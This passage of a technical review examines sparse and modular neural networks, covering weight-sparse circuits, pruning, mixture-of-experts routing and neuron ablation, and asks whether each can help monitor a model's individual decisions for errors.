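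Their own data partly support their warning that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. In one experiment, they restricted every node in a circuit to two values and measured how much worse the circuit performed. A node that still works under this restriction is easier to describe, because only whether it is on or off matters. The results were noisy, but among models with the same total number of weights, those with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance. By this measure, extra weight sparsity made the circuits smaller but harder to describe.

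Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its activations on other texts, and swaps nodes' activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test.

### Counting brackets with an average

To find out whether the small circuits were understandable, Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day.

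In the bracket-counting task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is inside another list. The circuit does this in three steps.

1. Each opening bracket writes a signal to three channels of the residual stream. These channels act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 combines the three signals into one. Attention heads can give some earlier positions much more weight than others, but this one weights them almost equally, so it computes the average of the bracket signal over all the text so far. It writes the result to channel 1249, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
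3. A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. The head has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the scores of the tokens. When the depth is low, the sink wins and the head writes almost nothing, so the model closes one bracket. When the depth is high enough, the tokens win, and the head writes a signal that makes the model close two.

The weakness is in the second step, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the bracket signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.08. In a text of 20 tokens, a flat list gives 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list gives 2/20 = 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops to 2/40 = 0.05 and the model closes only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment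 before a flat list raises the average from 0.05 to 0.1, so the model closes one bracket too many.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the sparse model's circuit and then produced them. They confirmed the long-list failure in the full, unpruned model, and found that dense models of similar ability, which are much harder to read, make the same mistake.

This example uses a network's structure to predict its behaviour on particular inputs, and sparsity made the work easier. But the prediction came from knowing that the circuit averages where it should count, which the model's weight sparsity does not show. That sparsity is the same for every list, long or short. Sparsity also did not make all the circuits equally easy to trace. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of their network, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels in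 the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the attention channels and neurons that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task to guide the search.

A monitor built from this circuit could read channel 1249, which has a value on every input. Gao and colleagues report that the long-list errors closely follow that value. But in the example above, the value is 0.05 both for the short flat list, where the model is right, and for the long nested list, where it is wrong, so the monitor would also need the length of the text to tell them apart. A simple rule that flags long lists might do about as well without looking inside the network, although someone would still have had to understand the circuit to think of that rule. Gao and colleagues didn't test either kind of monitor, so there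 is no flag rate or share of errors caught to compare with output confidence.

The losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. Forcing most weights to zero therefore seems to have had little effect on which tokens a model predicts poorly.

### Small circuits that predict the wrong answer

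A small, readable circuit can still be misleading. Drori (2026) repeated the experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple English stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. In the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than in the other tasks.

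Drori then checked whether the circuits work the same way as the full models. One task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the last word has to match the gender of the first character. The search for a circuit used only sentences with one male and one female character. A circuit can get these right by matching the first character's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both characters have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong.

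The full model was right on 81 per cent of the same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences. Anyone who used such a circuit to predict the model's answers on those sentences would usually have been wrong, even though the circuit did well on the sentences used to find it.

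In another test, Drori searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, ending the sentence with "is" after a male name and with "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. That is more than the 10 or so nodes needed for the ordinary pronoun task, but it shows that the search can put together behaviour that the model doesn't have. Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. For example, one responded to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model.

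Part of the problem may come from LayerNorm. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the activations, and LayerNorm scales up whatever is left. A signal that was one of many small contributions in the full model can then determine the answer by itself. When Drori held the scaling at its full-model values, the circuits became much larger. They predicted the same-gender sentences better in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

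Drori's circuits are not exactly comparable with OpenAI's because Drori set discarded activations to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori regards the results as evidence against the search method, not against weight-sparse training itself. One reader of the post proposed a stricter search, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to ablate to make the loss as high as possible.

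The bracket circuit is more convincing than these because Gao and colleagues tested its predictions about unusual inputs on the full model. Without such a test, a good score on the original task is weak evidence of how a circuit will perform elsewhere. Even a circuit that passes predicts only which answer the model will give, and neither Gao and colleagues nor Drori tested whether anything in a circuit shows that an answer is wrong.

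### Describing single weights

Finding a circuit requires choosing a task first. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids this by studying one nonzero weight at a time. The method sets the weight to zero, runs the model on a large body of text and finds the positions where its predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions meant to describe what those positions have in common. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best description was that the current token is "import" or "from".

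To test a description, the method removes the weight everywhere except where the description holds, and measures how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − loss of the intact model) / (loss without the weight − loss of the intact model).

A second figure, the inverse, is the same calculation with the weight restored only where the description does not hold. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description holds lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A weight counts as interpretable when the recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The description must also be false at half or more of the positions, since one that is always true would recover everything.

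The study applied this test to weights from the MLPs of four models: OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score over ten new samples of text reliably met the threshold.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
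|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The strictest test widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models, because most of the apparent successes in the dense ones depended on the sample of text. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.) Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models. Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to describe, and in the sparse models roughly a quarter of them passed the strictest test.

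These descriptions apply to individual inputs. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, several of which specify numbers with one, two or three digits. A person could use these descriptions to predict which of the weights should matter in a new line of code. But the score adds up effects over the whole text, so a description can pass even if it is wrong about many positions where the weight has a small effect.

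A larger obstacle for monitoring is that the descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does, as the study points out. Someone who knows that a weight matters after "import" still can't tell whether the model's next token is right. Even in the best of the four models, most nonzero weights have no reliable description. The new samples came from the same kind of text as the old one, so it is unclear how well the descriptions would hold up on unfamiliar inputs, where a monitor might be most useful. The study did not use the descriptions to detect errors.

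### Eight active neurons at a time

Korznikov and colleagues limited activations instead of weights. Their five-layer Sparse Transformer allows at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active. To check whether the neurons had specialised, they picked 100 at random and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, describe each neuron from the passages that activated it most. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini then predicted whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. The neuron was active in half of them.

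Accuracy was 86.6 per cent for the Sparse Transformer, where guessing would give 50. It was 66.7 per cent for a dense model with the same number of neurons, and 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, which needed only an eighth as many neurons. The comparison between models with the same number of neurons is more informative, because it shows that having more neurons can't explain most of the gain.

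Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One dense neuron combined neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This fits the superposition hypothesis and helps explain why limiting activity makes single neurons easier to describe.

The description test comes closer to per-input monitoring than a count of nonzero weights, since GPT-4o-mini has to judge one example at a time. However, it judges only whether a neuron is active, on an artificially balanced set of examples. With 8 of 8,192 neurons active, the average neuron is active at about one position in a thousand. If GPT-4o-mini were right 86.6 per cent of the time on both active and silent positions, then in a text of 100,000 tokens it would find about 85 of the 98 positions where such a neuron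 is active, but it would also wrongly flag about 13,400 where the neuron is silent. A description can therefore show broadly what a neuron responds to and still be a poor guide to whether it is active at a given position.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind single predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to a circuit, with the others set to zero, until the circuit produced at least 95 per cent of the original probability. The resulting circuit had eleven neurons, including some that respond to words in the prompt, some that represent the character's hunger and some that promote verbs.

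They did the same for 15 more prompts, and for all but one of the 16 they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons. These circuits ranged from 3 to 49 neurons, with a median of 12. All the predictions came from the same network, with the same cap on active neurons, so the cap alone didn't determine how many neurons a person would have to examine to follow a prediction.

Small circuits were also sometimes incomplete. In a text about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction of "mirror", but removing them left about 90 per cent of the word's probability in place. The model evidently had other ways to reach the same word, so someone who monitored only those three neurons could miss a change in the prediction that arose elsewhere in the network.

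This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that sparsity can help people explain a single decision. But every prompt had an obvious continuation, to which the model gave a probability of more than 80 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits for wrong predictions, so it is not known whether those circuits are larger or more unusual than the circuits for correct ones, or look the same. A monitor could use circuits to detect mistakes only if there were some such difference.

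### Losing specialised neurons while a global score holds steady

More sparsity isn't always better for interpretability, even at the level of neurons. In the widest and most sparsely active model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, 22.9 per cent of neurons were dead, meaning almost never active. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) studied this kind of loss in a network for simple images.

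Their network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into ten numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 neurons to its internal activations and gradually cut the number that could be active from 500 to 50. The images came from two artificial datasets in which every image has known properties, such as shape, size and colour.

They tracked two measures. The first, the mutual information gap, is a global score for the ten numbers, and is high when each property of the image is captured mainly by one number. The second, used for the sparse autoencoder, is the count of specialised neurons, those whose activity carries a lot of information about a single property. On the more complex collection, Shapes3D, the number of specialised neurons fell from 905 to 328 and the share of dead neurons rose from 4.8 to 62.7 per cent. The mutual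 information gap declined only gradually. When they encouraged sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed limit, only 86 specialised neurons were left.

Roy and colleagues describe this as global quality holding up while "local" interpretability, meaning that of single neurons, collapses. But they classify a neuron as specialised or dead by its activity over a whole set of images, then count such neurons across the network. Both measures therefore describe the network as a whole, and neither concerns a single image. Roy and colleagues recommend tracking dead neurons as an early warning that the network's representations are deteriorating, but they did not test whether dead neurons, or anything else they measured, could identify images that the network handles badly.

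The size of the effect is also uncertain. The global score describes the ten numbers and the neuron count describes the attached autoencoder, so the two could differ partly because they measure separate parts of the system. The final global score on Shapes3D was 0.183 with a standard deviation of 0.094, with three runs per condition, so a moderate decline would be hard to detect. For the simpler collection, one of the paper's tables lists 1,188 specialised neurons after the cut and another lists the same number before it, though the Shapes3D figures are consistent.

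### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A member of the team writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the approach makes it easy to be sure that interactions are sparse, but that this "comes at a terrible cost". Much of the gap is due to hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built to multiply these blocks can do roughly 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

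Sparse models are also hard to scale. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its performance and made its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the later survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. Even if larger models can be trained, Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and people might need automated tools to understand them.

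One way around the extra compute that sparse models need is to use one to study an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models for narrow but important areas such as deception, which would take less compute than covering everything a large model does. A monitor could then read the sparse version of the dense model's activations while the dense model runs. They have not tried this, and whether it worked would depend on how accurately the bridges translate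 the activations on each input.

Attention can be made sparse after a model has been trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attended to only a few earlier tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original, and tracing how one feature influenced another on a given prompt took fewer components. This makes a single output easier to explain, but the survey doesn't report whether it makes a wrong output easier to spot.

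Limiting the number of active neurons requires a smaller increase in model size than removing weights does, at least in small models. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models of different widths and activity limits that a model limited to 8 active neurons needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons as one limited to 64 to reach the same loss. These models all have five layers and were trained on children's stories, so the estimate may not hold for large models. Special training may be unnecessary for some purposes, since Arora and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders.

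## Pruned and clustered networks: does modular wiring mean modular decisions?

Training a sparse network from the start takes a lot of computation, and pruning a trained one takes less. Researchers set the weights that seem to matter least to zero and usually train the rest a little further to recover accuracy. Early experiments suggested that pruning also makes networks more modular, which raised the hope that a person could study one group of neurons at a time and ignore the others.

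### Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself

A low n-cut is not very informative for a pruned network, because almost any graph with few connections is easy to divide. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled copies with the same spectral method, and compare the n-cuts. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its copies, the number and sizes of its weights can't fully explain its low n-cut.

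Some of the same researchers had already tried this in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They trained MLPs on small images, pruned 90 per cent of the weights and divided each network into four groups. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more modular (had a lower n-cut) than all 320 of their shuffled copies, as were seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on small photographs, one was more modular than all its copies and five were less modular than all of theirs.

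Even the clothing networks were far from cleanly divided. Their n-cut averaged 1.88 over four groups, so about 47 per cent of the connection strength at a typical group's neurons was with neurons in other groups.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were about as modular as their shuffled copies, but networks that memorised 3,000 of them reached an average n-cut of 1.88, the same as the clothing networks. The clothing networks classify about 89 per cent of new images correctly. The memorising networks would get only about 10 per cent right, because there are ten possible labels and the labels are unrelated to the pixels. This matters for monitoring because the two kinds of network had the same average n-cut, although only the clothing networks are usually right on new images.

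Later work by Filan and colleagues, which replaces the 2020 paper, found that the effect depends on the type of network. Pruning lowered the n-cut of MLPs, and MLPs trained with dropout, which silences random neurons during training, were also more modular than their shuffled copies. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks (CNNs), a common design for images, more modular than their copies. Unpruned large CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were reliably more modular than 99 of their 100 copies.

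Filan and colleagues also found a hint that modularity can reflect a division of labour. They trained MLPs on pairs of digits placed side by side. The networks were more modular relative to their copies when the task was to give the last digit of the sum, which favours processing the two halves separately, than when both halves showed the same digit.

### What the groups do

A group of strongly connected neurons does not necessarily have a recognisable function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested such groups for two signs of a function, importance and coherence. They called a group important if removing it lowered accuracy more than removing random neurons did, and coherent if its neurons responded to similar features or mattered for the same classes. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the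 same layer.

Most of the networks had more highly important groups than chance would produce, but the typical group was not always more important than a random one. Removing a typical group did roughly one and a half times as much damage as removing a random one in VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, but only about half as much in a similar network trained on small photographs.

A single artificial image could usually excite a whole group more strongly than it could a random group of neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a group respond to related visual features. But the groups did not correspond to classes. Removing a group tended to spread the damage across classes more evenly than removing random neurons did, even in VGG-16, so a person checking whether a picture really shows a truck could not look only at a "truck group".

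The networks may not have been modular enough. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured the share of squared weight that stays inside groups. The share was about 0.6 in an ordinary CNN divided into two groups, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They then trained networks with an extra loss term that rewards a high share, using four groups fixed in advance. An earlier method, brain-inspired modular training, places neurons in space, penalizes long connections and sometimes swaps neurons to shorten them. Golechha and colleagues note that the swaps require a lot of computation, while their own measure requires little and works with ordinary training.

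The training made the networks much more modular but did not make the groups more specialised. Golechha and colleagues tested this by switching off one group, or all groups but one. In a CNN trained on small photographs, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary CNN also specialised in particular classes. In Google's language model Gemma, the groups hardly specialised in types of chemistry question, with or without the extra term. The modular version also did worse on the questions.

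They also tested GPT-2 on individual pieces of text. In the ordinary model, three or four groups could often predict the right answer on their own, compared with usually only one or two in the modular model. This measurement applies to a single input, but it requires the right answer, which a monitor doesn't have.

The circuits did get smaller. For the small photographs, the circuit for a class averaged 61 per cent more parameters in the ordinary CNN than in the modular one. Only 1,024 of the CNN's 271,424 parameters connect different groups, so deleting them all could not explain the difference, and the training must have reorganised the circuits. Golechha and colleagues didn't run this test on language models because their search for circuits takes too much computation.

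### Pruning a vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether pruning an existing network brings the same benefit. The main network was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that assigns each image to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang pruned it mainly with Wanda, which removes the weights whose size multiplied by their typical input is smallest.

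After pruning 70 or 90 per cent of the weights, Zhang retrained the network briefly, either on the correct labels or to imitate the original's outputs. Because retraining alone changes a network, Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy on the labels in the same way, as a control. The original classified 83.7 per cent of images correctly, and the control 81.6 per cent. Among the pruned networks retrained on labels, accuracy was 80.4 per cent after 70 per cent pruning and 61.5 per cent after 90 per cent pruning.

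The comparison covers five levels: weights, single neurons, sparse autoencoder features, circuits for single classes, and attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter for a prediction. The table gives one measure for each level. Both pruned networks in the table were retrained on labels.

| Level | Measure | Dense | Dense, retrained | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap (higher is more modular) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
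| Neurons | Separation of classes (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| SAE features | Separation of classes (higher is better) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not compared |
| Class circuits | Size, % of nodes (lower is simpler) | 15.0 | +0.24 points | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Attribution maps | Advantage over a random order of pixels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap, which uses the same idea as Filan and colleagues' test, is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the network's own cut. Pruning 70 per cent of the weights doubled the gap and pruning 90 per cent nearly quadrupled it, while retraining without pruning left it unchanged. Much of the increase comes from the positions of the pruned weights. When Zhang's shuffles kept the zeros in place, the gap at 70 per cent pruning was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

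In the control, retraining without pruning lowered the score for how well neurons separate classes from 0.853 to 0.773. The network pruned by 70 per cent scored 0.791, so pruning recovered part of that loss, although it seems harmful when compared only with the original network. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning had the opposite effect on this score.

### Comparing circuits fairly

In Zhang's study, a class circuit is a set of nodes that is enough to reproduce whether the network assigns an image to a given class. The network has 74,160 nodes, including MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. The search for a circuit learns a mask for each node and mean-ablates the nodes outside the circuit, as in Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers, but Zhang made three choices to keep the search from favouring one network over another.

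The circuits have to match the network's decisions rather than the correct labels. A search that used the labels would reward a circuit for correcting the network's mistakes, and that circuit would no longer describe the network.

Zhang also limited a side effect of LayerNorm that Drori had described, which scales up the activations left in a circuit when the others are removed. Zhang uses the full network's LayerNorm divisor whenever it is larger than the circuit's.

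Without this limit, the dense network's circuits became much less faithful, while those of the 90 per cent pruned network became only slightly less faithful. A dense circuit would then need extra nodes to reach the same faithfulness, which would make the pruned circuits look smaller.

The remaining choice was to compare circuits only at equal fidelity, since a circuit can always be made smaller by letting it reproduce the network less well. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. If a heavily pruned network assigns only 20 of 100 test images to a class, a circuit that never predicts the class agrees with it 80 per cent of the time. Zhang used Cohen's kappa instead:

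κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For the circuit that never predicts the class, the agreement expected by chance is also 80 per cent, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For each of 100 classes, Zhang found the lowest κ that any network's circuit had reached and trimmed the other circuits until their κ fell to that level. For the American alligator, this reduced the dense circuit from 16.7 to 15.8 per cent of the nodes.

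At equal fidelity, the four networks pruned with Wanda had larger circuits than the dense network. The difference was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes on top of 11,000. Retraining accounts for some of this. In a separate comparison, the retrained dense network's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and those of the network pruned by 70 per cent were another 0.58 points larger. The pruned networks' class circuits were also no more separate than the dense network's. About 2.7 per cent of the dense network's nodes belonged to at least 90 per cent of its class circuits, and this shared core was slightly larger in the pruned networks.

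The evidence that pruning enlarges circuits is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't shrink them. When Zhang replaced discarded nodes with their activations on other images instead of their average activation, the network pruned by 70 per cent still had larger circuits than the dense network, but the one pruned by 90 per cent no longer differed reliably from it. Circuits did not reliably shrink under any of the other settings Zhang tried, including different penalties on size and a different measure of fidelity.

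Pruning makes circuits much smaller when we count weights instead of nodes. For every 1,000 weights in the dense network, an average circuit has 228. Pruning by 70 per cent leaves 300 weights, and the circuit has 24.2 per cent of those, or about 73. Pruning by 90 per cent leaves 100, of which the circuit has about 25. The circuits shrink by factors of three and nine only because the whole network has shrunk. Their share of the surviving weights rises slightly, and a person would have just as many nodes to interpret.

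This doesn't contradict the smaller circuits found in weight-sparse transformers or in Golechha and colleagues' CNNs. Zhang suggests that training can organise a network's computation around sparsity or modularity, whereas pruning removes weights after dense training has already organised the computation. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch would test this explanation, but Zhang has not done so.

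### Putting the weights back

A circuit that reproduces a decision may still miss what the decision depends on in the full network. To check this, Zhang identified one class's circuit in the dense network, pruned the network by 70 per cent without retraining, and then restored only the removed weights that lay inside that circuit.

The restored weights were a few per cent of the total, but they undid 93 per cent of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the right class, summed over classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42 per cent. In a stricter test, Zhang compared the weights in the class's own circuit with weights outside it, matched by layer and by the score that Wanda uses to rank weights. Restoring the circuit's weights undid 94 per cent of the damage, and restoring the matched weights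 undid 8 per cent. For the American alligator, pruning reduced accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92 per cent.

This is good evidence that the circuits contain what each class depends on, and it goes beyond the usual test of whether a circuit reproduces an output. Classes with larger circuits in the dense network tended to lose more accuracy when Zhang pruned 90 per cent of the weights (rank correlation about 0.4). An association remained after Zhang controlled for six other known factors, including the dense network's uncertainty.

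A class circuit is still an average over the images of a class. As with Gao and colleagues' circuits, one mask applies to every input, so the circuit is the same for the alligators that the network recognises and for those it gets wrong. A large circuit might justify more caution about a class, but the correlation concerns an image's true class, and a monitor has access only to the class the network chose, which is different when the network makes a mistake. These experiments come closer to single decisions than the n-cut does, because they show what one kind of decision depends on, but they don't distinguish between individual decisions of that kind.

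### Attribution maps of pruned networks

Of the five levels, only attribution maps, also called saliency maps, explain one image at a time. Zhang scored them with a deletion test, which removes pixels in the map's ranked order, highest first, and tracks the probability the network gives its original prediction. If the probability falls quickly, the area under the probability curve is small, which researchers usually take as a sign of a good map.

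Pruning improved the maps' scores, but pruned networks lose confidence whichever pixels are removed. When pixels were removed in random order, the area was 0.394 for the dense network, 0.317 after 70 per cent pruning and 0.093 after 90 per cent pruning. The maps' advantage over a random order is the fairer measure, and it fell from 0.18 to 0.14 and then to 0.01. At 90 per cent pruning, the maps were almost no better than chance at picking out the pixels behind a prediction.

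The deletion test measures how well a map fits the network's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong, so a map with a high score may give no sign of an error.

### Which experts handled the input

Modularity in the other sense, where a network switches components on and off, does leave a separate trace for every input. Many current language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many small feedforward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router usually scores every expert with a linear map and selects the highest. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each of its 48 layers.

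The number of active experts is always the same, so it carries no information about whether a decision is right. The choice of experts varies, and it reveals a great deal about the text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network that recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages from the expert choices alone. This matters for privacy, but a monitor normally has the text already.

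A router's choice of experts would be more useful if each expert had a clear speciality. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that the choices simply reflect how similar two tokens' activations are, because a linear router must give similar scores to similar activations. They found the resulting patterns hard for people to interpret. In deeper layers, for instance, unrelated texts could activate nearly the same experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that no single concept describes when an expert is active, though a combination of several SAE features makes the choices understandable. The choice of expert also leaves out part of the computation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the neurons that matter inside an expert differ between subject areas, in ways that routing alone can't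 account for.

Routing is informative for some questions about a single step. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used a language model to label each step in Qwen3-30B-A3B's written reasoning as one of six kinds, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. They then trained linear probes to predict the label of each token's step. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each kind of step equal weight. A probe on the router scores from nine layers reached 0.659, compared with 0.658 for the best probe on the much larger residual stream and 0.096 for always guessing the most common kind.

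This means a property of the network's process can be monitored on each input. However, the labels describe what a step does, not whether it is correct. A model also assigned them from the text alone, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could obtain them without looking at the router.

The router's choice is least reliable on the hardest tokens, where a monitor would need it most. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's chosen experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size. It scored each set by the probability it gave to the next token in a solution known to be correct. When the alternatives gave that token an average probability of 50 per cent or less, the router's set in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random pick. The best set raised the token's probability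 from 40 to 61 per cent on average.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, which computes the loss only for the experts the router chose and so gives no information about how others would have done. The router's choice of experts for a difficult token is therefore poor evidence that they suit it. But the experiment included only correct solutions, so it doesn't test whether routing can reveal an error.

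A router's uncertainty might be a better warning than its choices. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers were less confident on text whose words had been shuffled or reversed. But *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that router uncertainty in models that label the parts of street scenes was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. Shuffled text is also much easier to recognise as unusual than a normal question that a model gets wrong.

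Two studies from 2026 directly tested whether routing predicts errors. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) built predictors from routing measures such as the total probability that the router gives to the experts it selects. In 13 of 18 combinations of model, task and verifier, these predictors found bad reasoning steps better than predictors built from the output probabilities. The verifiers judged whole steps, so this does not show which token went wrong.

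*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) presents InnerExpert, a detector that estimates whether each token in an answer belongs to a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement. InnerExpert combines six measures of routing with measures of attention and activations that are available in any transformer. A language model produced the training labels by comparing the answers with reference texts. The table gives the average AUROC over five sets of questions for two models, OLMoE and Gemma 4.

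| Signal for each token | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router uncertainty | 0.574 | 0.446 |
| Effective number of experts used so far | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| Uncertainty of the output probabilities | 0.639 | 0.541 |
| InnerExpert, all its signals combined | 0.736 | 0.753 |

No single routing measure worked well on both models, and on Gemma 4 router uncertainty was slightly worse than guessing. The combination did considerably better than any signal alone, but part of that advantage may come from its being trained on labels, which the single signals were not. The comparison for tokens also didn't include a trained probe on ordinary activations.

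The results for whole answers allow a fairer comparison because they include HaluNet, a trained detector that uses output probabilities and activations but no routing. InnerExpert scored 0.882 against HaluNet's 0.851 on OLMoE, and 0.912 against 0.901 on Gemma 4. These gains are small, and the paper's main results do not include InnerExpert without its routing measures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which experts were active. Collecting all the signals and running the detector also roughly tripled the time needed to generate an answer.

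## Removing neurons: average importance and importance on one input

A router's choices show which experts handled a token, but not which neurons inside them mattered. The direct way to find out is to remove a neuron and see what changes. Neuron importance is usually the average of that change over many inputs, but each term in the average is a measurement on a single input:

importance of neuron i on input x = loss on x with i ablated − loss on x with the network intact.

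Suppose removing neuron A adds 10 to the loss on one input in 1,000 and nothing on the rest, while removing neuron B adds 0.01 on every input. Both have an average importance of 0.01. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, removing B lowers that probability by about 1 per cent, which rarely matters. Removing A divides it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, on the one input in 1,000 that it affects. A third neuron whose removal adds 0.02 on every input would rank above A, so a list of the neurons with the highest average importance could easily leave A out.

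Importance on one input can also be negative when the neuron pushes the network towards a wrong answer. A neuron that lowers the loss by 1 on half the inputs and raises it by 1 on the other half has an average importance of zero.

A monitor can't calculate any of these values while the network runs, because calculating the loss requires the correct answer. It can only measure how much an ablation changes the output, such as the probability of the token the network chose. That shows which neurons the decision depended on, but not whether the decision was right, because a wrong decision may depend on its neurons just as heavily.

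### Estimating importance without removing every neuron
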